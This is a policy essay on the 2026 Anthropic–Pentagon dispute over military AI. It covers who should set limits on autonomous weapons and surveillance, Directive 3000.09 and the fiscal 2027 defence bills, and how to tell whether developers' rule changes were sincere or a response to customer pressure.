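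Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A bank choosing between two similar models might reasonably pick the one whose developer is not in a dispute with the government, even if the bank has no military business and agrees with Anthropic about autonomous weapons.

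## Who should decide what a military may do with AI?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed at least as much about who was entitled to set limits on military AI as about what the limits should be. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, thought the elected government should set them, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a developer could also put conditions on its own product. Others want Congress to write rules for every supplier, and in 2026 Congress began drafting some.

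### The elected government

The case for leaving the decision to the government rests on accountability, so it doesn't require the government to be wise. Citizens disagree about war and surveillance, and elections let them choose who decides and remove people who decide badly, which they can't do with Anthropic's leaders. The government also has to defend the country and takes the blame if it fails.

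This is a good argument about who should command the army, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help. A welder who leaves a shipyard because she objects to submarines takes nothing away from other voters, and the navy can hire another welder. Some drug companies have refused to sell their products for executions, but the many American states where executions are legal kept the right to carry them out, and several found other drugs or methods. A refusal becomes more like a veto when the buyer has no other supplier, which was nearly the Pentagon's position in February 2026. But "veto" is an odd word for a limit the government agreed to when it signed Anthropic's contract in 2025.

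Voters also can't judge decisions they don't know about. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that the American military has used AI for targeting since at least 2019, when it used the Maven system in the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. A book by the journalist Katrina Manson revealed this in March 2026, two presidential elections later.

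In June, a Pentagon official disclosed in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work in the Iran war. The official said this work had helped the military deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". In March, the New York Times had reported that the Pentagon was not yet using xAI's models on its classified systems, so even people who followed the subject closely may have been misinformed.

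The government also interprets the laws that are supposed to restrain it. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted this interpretation. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a contractor, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Before that ruling, a supplier that had promised to allow "any lawful use" would have had little basis for objecting. Sometimes no law restricts the government at all, as with much of the location data it can buy.

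It is hard to tell what American voters want. Defense One (2026) reported that their distrust of AI remains high compared with that in other countries, but this distrust doesn't show whom they would trust to control it. Someone who distrusts chatbots might want a developer to refuse military work, or just want the Pentagon to test the software longer.

### The developer

The best reason to give a developer a say is that it knows where its product fails, which can be hard to guess. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An officer who had used it only in summer might have trusted it far too much. But these results also show that testing can reveal such faults.

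This expertise supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that the models were not reliable enough, and his company is well placed to judge that. How much privacy Americans should give up to catch foreign spies is a political question. Anthropic's engineers can tell Congress what a model can work out from scattered records, and they can decline to help, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide it for the country.

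Developers also bear some responsibility for harm they can foresee. If a company knew that its model often mistook ambulances for army trucks, it couldn't put all the blame on the officer who relied on the model. Responsibility is harder to assign when many people and systems contribute. After the strike on the school in Minab, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven and the officials behind it were much more responsible than Claude. Baker thought that Maven had relied on old information, because the school had once been part of a military compound (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If he was right, a limit on how the military used Claude might have made no difference. Just Security also cites recent reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

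Some politicians accept that a supplier may set conditions. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Navy combat pilot, said it was reasonable to expect any contractor to think there were "things we should and shouldn't be doing within the U.S. military". Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) also quoted Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, who called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric".

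A developer's limits are a poor substitute for law, because the developer can change them whenever its interests or opinions change. Anthropic may have been right to let the Pentagon's partners use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but a citizen who had relied on its earlier restrictions had no vote on the change.

The small number of leading developers is another problem. If the three best all refused to let the military use their models to defend a particular ally, the Pentagon could use a weaker model, but the three companies would have an influence on foreign policy that nobody gave them.

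A developer can make its limits easier to accept by keeping them few, stating them before the sale and not asking to approve individual operations. The government then knows what it is buying and has time to find another supplier. Anthropic's two limits mostly met this standard, although its alleged offer to grant exceptions by phone did not.

### Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Michael himself appealed to Congress when he argued that a company should not add its own policies. A developer also can't prevent a military use by refusing alone, because the military needs only one willing supplier. If Congress bans the use, that supplier can't sell AI for it either, and the others lose no business by refusing.

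Congress has weaknesses of its own. Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a ban in three days, while a defence bill takes most of a year. Legislators often settle disagreements with vague wording or by letting officials waive a rule. The executive then has to enforce the law against itself, and people can rarely sue over a secret programme that they can't prove affected them.

Anyone who wants Congress to decide must accept that it might pass a law requiring every military AI contract to permit any lawful use. Such a law would give that requirement a firmer democratic basis than Hegseth's memo did, though a company could still choose not to sell to the military.

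### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Without a law on fully autonomous weapons, the main American rules are still those in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill by Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, helps to explain the difference by counting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank.

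Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. A commander might meet it by deciding where to release a drone, for how long and against which kind of target, without approving each attack.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. The directive exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones.

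| Example | Under the directive | Under Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| A missile steers itself to a tank that an officer picked | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Allowed |
| A supervised gun shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Forbidden if read literally, though Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception |
| A drone searches a valley and destroys any tank it finds | Autonomous, so normally needs senior approval | Forbidden |
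| Software lists 50 targets and an officer approves each one | Generally not covered, because the software is not a weapon | Allowed |

The exemption for defending bases weakens one of Michael's arguments. He told Amodei that the Pentagon did not distinguish defensive from offensive weapons, but its own directive makes a similar distinction in its rules for which weapons need review. The two sides could have borrowed that wording for their contract. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, defines similar terms. "Local defense" means defending a specific area or a valuable object for an approved period, and a "materiel target" can be a missile or a drone but never a person.

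The directive also doesn't cover most of the military's known uses of Claude, such as helping to produce target lists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".

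On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. His stated aim of speed gave senators a reason to put the existing safeguards into law, though an update need not loosen the rules. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wanted an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

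### The bills of 2026

Congress had already passed nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the defence act for fiscal 2026. They dealt mainly with how the Pentagon organises its work. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, many were meant to speed up adoption, while others required the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess models.

The bill for fiscal 2027 goes further. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Madeline Field (2026) described the House and Senate versions as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and counted more than a dozen AI provisions in the Senate version. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved that version in June by 18 votes to 9. The committee's Republican majority accepted its rules on autonomous weapons, which, according to Liang, largely follow a bill by the Democrats Chris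 Coons and Jack Reed and include substantial parts of another by Kelly.

The Senate committee would put the directive's review process into law and define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more fully. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and the Pentagon would keep a record of failures and near misses. The testing office may struggle with the extra work, because the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

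O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that Kelly's amendment would in effect override Trump's order by stopping the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A law overrides a presidential memorandum, but the amendment would let the Pentagon decide how much human judgement is "appropriate". Even so, Kelly voted against the whole bill because it would cost about $1.15 trillion and because of what he saw as the administration's lack of openness, including over the war with Iran.

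The House Armed Services Committee approved a simpler version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported. This version would direct the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more of the decisions. The committee placed the provision directly after one on deploying AI models rapidly.

### Would the bills cover Anthropic's two limits?

The Senate committee's text would not impose Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. It would allow the drone that hunts tanks in a valley if people could supervise and stop it and it met the other requirements. Liang described the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The text would, however, flatly ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

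In some ways, though, the committee's rules would do more than Anthropic's contract could. They would apply whichever company supplied the model. An inspector could also use the records to see how a weapon had chosen its targets, while Anthropic had no such records.

Schiff's bill would set tighter limits. It would require the Pentagon to name a commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and to confine a weapon to a set area, time and group of targets. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets, or types of targets, that a person had already selected. The bill still falls short of Anthropic's rule, because a commander could answer for a whole class of attacks without approving each one.

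None of the main Senate proposals fully defines meaningful human control, according to Just Security, which asks how much time and information operators need. Anthropic's limit left the same question open. The bill by Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, would instead require evidence that AI systems used to apply force make no more errors than trained people do.

Slotkin's bill comes closest to Anthropic's limit on surveillance. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The article also reported that the defence bill might ban autonomous systems from killing without human authorisation, although one authorisation might cover many attacks. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, some experts said that workarounds in the senators'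 bills could weaken them.

The committee chose weaker protection, and Liang found its text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed its requirement for privacy impact assessments, but these only make officials consider the risks. An office that wanted to search a city's phone locations could still do so after describing the effect on residents' privacy.

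Gillibrand's bill would make such a search harder without banning it. It would require a senior official's written approval to use AI for "domestic person-based analysis," and the Pentagon would normally have to tell Congress 15 days before first using that kind of system. The official must be an under secretary or higher, so Hegseth could apparently choose Michael. The bill covers only the Defense Department, so the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security could still run the same search under their own rules.

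By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It appears to be a compromise between the two chambers, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement. It was drafted for introduction in the House, and both chambers must pass it before the president can sign it.

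The sections on procurement and research appear from their headings to include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, but no general limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate committee's rules elsewhere, since the House had put its own provision on autonomous weapons in a later part of its bill, on cyberspace. Even if the committee's rules become law unchanged, a developer that wants a human to decide on each attack will still have to ask for that in a contract.

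## How can one tell a change of mind from giving way to a customer?

Developers mostly presented their new rules on military work as their own decisions, while many critics thought the companies were giving a powerful customer what it wanted. It is hard to choose between these explanations because a company is made up of people with different views and usually has several motives at once.

### What it means for a company to hold a value

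*Three kinds of collective attitudes*, by the philosopher Christian List, distinguishes three things people might mean when they talk about what Google wants. An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' opinions, such as the majority view in a staff survey. A common attitude is one that every member holds and knows the others hold. A corporate attitude belongs to the organisation as a whole, and is whatever state of the organisation guides its actions. List developed this idea of groups as agents with Philip Pettit. Some philosophers reject it and deny that organisations have desires at all.

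A company's attitude can differ from the opinions of the people in it. Suppose three executives agree that their company should sell a model to an intelligence agency only if the model is reliable enough and the agency is properly supervised. Ann thinks both are true, Ben trusts only the model, and Carla trusts only the supervision. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, but two of the three oppose the sale. The company sells if they vote on each condition separately, but not if they vote on the sale itself. It could therefore reverse its policy by changing how the executives vote, without any of them changing their mind.

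By List's definition, a published principle counts as a company's value only if it guides what the company does. In 2023 OpenAI's policy banned military uses, but the company would not say how it would apply the ban. Google's principles ruled out some kinds of surveillance until February 2025, but in 2021 Google had signed an Israeli contract that left it little power to enforce such a rule. Google's values may have changed years before it revised its published principles, or the surveillance principle may never have guided its cloud business.

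### Sour grapes

Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the merits of the options. Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, uses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. He worried about judging a society by whether people's wants are satisfied. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes seems to do it no harm, because it has already stopped wanting them.

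The fable of the fox and the grapes can be applied to the developers in two opposite ways. One is that OpenAI's old ban may itself have been sour grapes. In 2023 the company had no Pentagon contract within reach, which made it easy to disapprove of military work. If so, in dropping the ban OpenAI was reconsidering work it had dismissed too quickly.

By 2026, Hegseth's memo had all but ruled out selling to the Pentagon with firm written limits. A developer that then decided such limits were never worth much would be dismissing them because it couldn't get them. OpenAI's argument that its other safeguards worked better than a usage policy may be correct, but its satisfaction with its terms is weak evidence that they were good, since the Pentagon was offering little else.

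Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox's change of heart is flawed because the influence behind it is covert, meaning that it would stop working if the fox knew about it. The fox can't think "these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing that they are sour. But people often adjust to their circumstances deliberately, and nobody thinks they have been fooled. A violinist with an injured hand who sets out to love conducting knows exactly why she took it up and still wants to do it.

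Colburn adds that people can decide for themselves without being free of all influence. A customer can therefore legitimately change a developer's mind. For example, an intelligence analyst might point out that nobody can ask a human trafficker for consent before tracking him, which gives Anthropic a reason to revise its rule on consent. If an official instead threatens to cut Anthropic off from military contracts, the company has a motive to comply but no reason to think the use is any safer.

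Colburn's account doesn't apply neatly to companies. It concerns influences that people hide from themselves, but executives may know their motive and hide it from the public, which is ordinary deception. In a large company, the sales team may also know something that the people who write the policy don't.

Most decisions have more than one motive. Fortune (2024) interpreted Meta's announcement about Llama as partly patriotic and partly an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. It also noted that Meta had invested in Scale AI, which was adapting Llama for military planning. Meta's argument about China could still be right, though a reader might reasonably want an independent assessment of it. Evidence that a developer stood to gain also does little to show whether it changed its mind or gave way to a customer, because it would have stood to gain in either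 case.

### Six questions to ask

A sincere change of mind usually follows some new fact that bears on whether the old rule was right. It makes sense to check for one, but AI changes so fast that a company looking for a new fact will nearly always find one.

It also helps to know whether the company gave its reason before it was considering a contract. A reason given earlier can't have been invented to justify the deal. But people often discover that a rule is badly drafted only when a real case comes up. A library may not notice that its ban on food covers babies' milk until a mother arrives with a bottle, and the timing doesn't make its decision to change the rule any worse.

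It is easier to check whether a company told people what it had removed. Secrecy suggests that the company doubted its reasons would persuade anyone, though it may have believed in the change and wanted to avoid a row. Openness doesn't prove a change of mind either, since a company can be open about giving way to a customer.

A developer that changed its mind for a reason should also follow that reason when it is inconvenient. If it allows more uses because its models have become more reliable, it should forbid some uses when the models turn out to be less reliable than it thought. But almost any reason could in theory justify a stricter rule, and it may take years to find out whether a company will apply it that way.

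If a company's reason for loosening a rule is about the use itself, the change should apply to every customer with a similar use and similar safeguards. An exception for one large buyer looks more like a favour. But a company can also treat all customers alike by deleting the rule, and a narrow exception may be more careful than that.

Finally, a developer that gives up something significant to keep a limit probably believes in that limit. This shows sincerity but not good judgement, since people also make large sacrifices for bad ideas. The test is also unfair to developers that nobody has pressed to drop a limit, because they have had no chance to show what they would give up.

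### Six decisions

The table applies these questions to the four rule changes of 2024 and 2025 and to the choices that OpenAI and Anthropic made in February 2026.

| Decision | New facts? | Reason public before a deal was in view? | Announced openly? | Could the reason tighten a rule? | Same for comparable customers? | Limit kept at real cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban, January 2024 | Few, mainly a DARPA project that the ban seemed to cover | No | No | Yes, clarity could | Yes | Kept its weapons ban, cost unknown |
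| Anthropic writes exceptions, June 2024 | None given | Unknown | Yes | Yes, an agency's powers may be narrow | No, only chosen agencies, all unnamed | Kept several bans, cost unknown |
| Meta exempts five countries, November 2024 | Chinese military research using Llama, which Meta called irrelevant | No, contractors had already started | Partly | Yes, it could justify withholding models | No | None listed |
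| Google deletes its list, February 2025 | Yes, AI had spread widely since 2018 | Unknown, though a Pentagon contract followed in July | Partly | Yes, wider use could justify more care | Yes | None known |
| OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes", February 2026 | None known except the Pentagon's demand | No known earlier statement | Partly, with excerpts | Yes, if its own safeguards failed | Unknown | Three limits in a form the Pentagon accepted, no known cost |
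| Anthropic keeps the two limits, February 2026 | None needed, since it kept them | Yes, the limits were two years old | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic used it that way | Unknown | Yes |

OpenAI's first change is more ambiguous than its row in the table suggests. In August 2023, DARPA (2023) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as collaborators in its AI Cyber Challenge. The companies would offer their technology and expertise to teams competing to build cybersecurity systems. So for five months, OpenAI was publicly helping part of the Pentagon while its policy banned military uses.

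OpenAI later told The Washington Times (2024) that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed this sort of work. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, described the old rule more strongly in an interview quoted by Futurism, as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". Makanju also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024).

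OpenAI was already working with DARPA, a military agency, before it explained why it had changed its ban on military use, and it explained only when asked. But the partnership doesn't look much like giving way to a customer, because the DARPA contest was about protecting software that hospitals and power stations might use. The project is good evidence that the ban covered harmless work, but not that OpenAI needed to remove the whole ban.

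A month before announcing its exceptions, Anthropic listed some things it considers when it revises its policy, including how people use its models, changes in the law, and better tools for detecting misuse. It stated these reasons in advance, but they are very general, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was already talking to intelligence agencies at the time. If better detection is a reason to loosen the policy, Anthropic should have been more cautious on classified networks, where it can detect almost nothing, than with ordinary customers.

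Anthropic loosened its terms again in the autumn of 2025. In October, Axios reported that the company planned to let national security customers carry out cyber operations with a human involved, and to let Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it. Customers could also produce war games and training materials, and test possible future uses in a closed environment. A source said Anthropic had been considering the changes for months because AI models had become more capable and reliable.

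The timing is just as consistent with pressure, since Emil Michael and other officials had been complaining about Anthropic's terms since at least that summer. But Anthropic has also used the source's explanation against its own commercial interest. Four months later, Amodei defended the limit on weapons by saying the models were unreliable, and the limit on surveillance by saying they were becoming more capable. This is better evidence that Anthropic was applying a real criterion than anything in the other developers' announcements is for them.

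The key evidence in Meta's case is its response to Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which reported on the Chinese work with Llama. According to GZERO Media, the researchers thought their tool could one day help with intelligence analysis and command decisions. Meta said they had broken its terms and that it had taken unspecified action against them. It also called the role of a "single, and outdated" version of its model irrelevant to the competition with China. If Meta believed that, the discovery can't have changed its mind. Clegg pointed instead to China's investment in AI, which was already well known.

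Google has the best claim that circumstances had changed, because it wrote its list years before ChatGPT existed. But the spread of AI is a reason to rewrite the weapons pledge, perhaps to cover only products designed for weapons, not to drop it.

The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same demand from the same customer in the same week. No new fact about AI explains why OpenAI accepted. Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept, though OpenAI could have rushed the deal and still believed in it. Anthropic's refusal shows that it meant the two limits, but not that its earlier relaxations were equally principled.

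### The case for reconsideration

In January 2024, Semafor argued that Silicon Valley had broadly changed its mind about military work. It described the Google protests of 2018 as the high point of opposition to the Pentagon, and said that Russia's war in Ukraine and tension with China had since removed many of entrepreneurs' doubts. On this view, developers wrote their bans for a more peaceful world, then found that the bans kept them from helping democracies defend themselves.

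The dates are a problem for the part about Ukraine. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. OpenAI's military ban was in the policy that took effect a year later, and Meta's ban on military uses and Anthropic's on weapons were in policies from 2023. Of the four developers, only Google had written its rule before the war. The war could still have been a background influence, since people absorb such events slowly and a young company may keep an old clause for years because nobody has reason to look at it. But that wouldn't explain why the companies looked at their clauses when they did.

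Semafor's article also suggests that one answer is the Pentagon's "concerted effort" to win over Silicon Valley's start-ups. This is customer influence, but by persuasion, which Colburn's account allows.

The argument that the old bans were too broad is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on dates. A rule that forbids a clinic for veterans from using a chatbot is a bad rule, whoever benefits from changing it. Critics can accept this and still object to how much the developers removed. An example from Semafor complicates both positions. Ukraine used software that analyses large amounts of data to alert its artillery to Russian targets, which let the guns fire much faster. A ban on such software would have denied help to a country under attack. But a developer that forbids weapons work and permits data analysis can still end up helping to aim artillery.

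### The case for pressure

Abiri makes the most general version of the opposing argument, that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". His example is advertising, which Altman described in 2024 as a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced personalised advertisements. No government had asked for them, so ordinary commercial incentives were apparently enough to change OpenAI's position. Abiri blames the way companies are set up rather than bad faith, which makes his argument harder to answer because it could be true even if every executive was sincere.

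Anthropic is the obvious counterexample to Abiri's rule. It kept its two limits when they became extremely inconvenient in February 2026, and Abiri himself writes that it resisted "more forcefully than any major AI company". He could reply that Anthropic had by then given up most of its other restrictions, so his rule held for those.

Critics who look at particular changes rely on three kinds of evidence, one of which is timing. Fortune (2024) pointed out that news of OpenAI's Pentagon projects came a week after it dropped the ban, and connected this with later signs of interest in defence, including a hire from Palantir. The sequence is suggestive, but the Pentagon was hardly an eager customer. In November 2023, the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. But the department had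 also found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, so OpenAI could foresee demand.

The second kind of evidence is the direction of the changes, though it is weaker where a developer started with a ban on all military use. All four developers loosened their military rules, and one might expect at least one to have tightened them if they had simply been thinking harder. But OpenAI could not have made its ban much stricter in January 2024, and neither could Meta that November.

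This answers the objection for the first step, but less well for later ones. In about two years, OpenAI went from cybersecurity tools to air defence, then to "warfighting" prototypes, then to all lawful purposes. A company that was only correcting an overbroad rule would presumably have stopped before that point. The developers might say that improvements in the technology justified each step. They would need to give that justification each time, but OpenAI's announcements often described the mildest part of the work.

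OpenAI also moved the other way in March 2026, when it strengthened its contract language on surveillance after complaints from staff, users and lawyers. That was giving way to pressure too, but few of the people who criticise OpenAI for yielding to the Pentagon would want it to have ignored those complaints. People therefore seem to judge whether those applying the pressure had a good argument, as well as whether the company yielded.

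The third kind of evidence is vague wording. Lucy Suchman told The Intercept it seemed plausible that OpenAI's 2024 policy "evades the question of military contracting". A company would write that sort of rule if it wanted to leave room for deals it had not yet negotiated, or if it hadn't made up its mind. But more precise wording was possible, because Anthropic named some permitted and forbidden uses five months later.

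RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cited Meta's exemption as a case where stated ethical principles "appear to have been ignored" (RSIS, 2025). That wording is too strong for a change Meta announced, since a company can revise a principle without ignoring it. It better describes any work Meta's partners began while the ban still applied to them.

If a future defense secretary dropped the demand for "any lawful use", developers' responses could provide a better test than any of these. A developer that had accepted the demand reluctantly would have good reason to ask for written limits again, while one that had come to believe that elected governments should decide would not ask, and might say why. But a developer that had stopped wanting limits only because it could not get them might not ask either, at least until somebody reminded it that they were now available.
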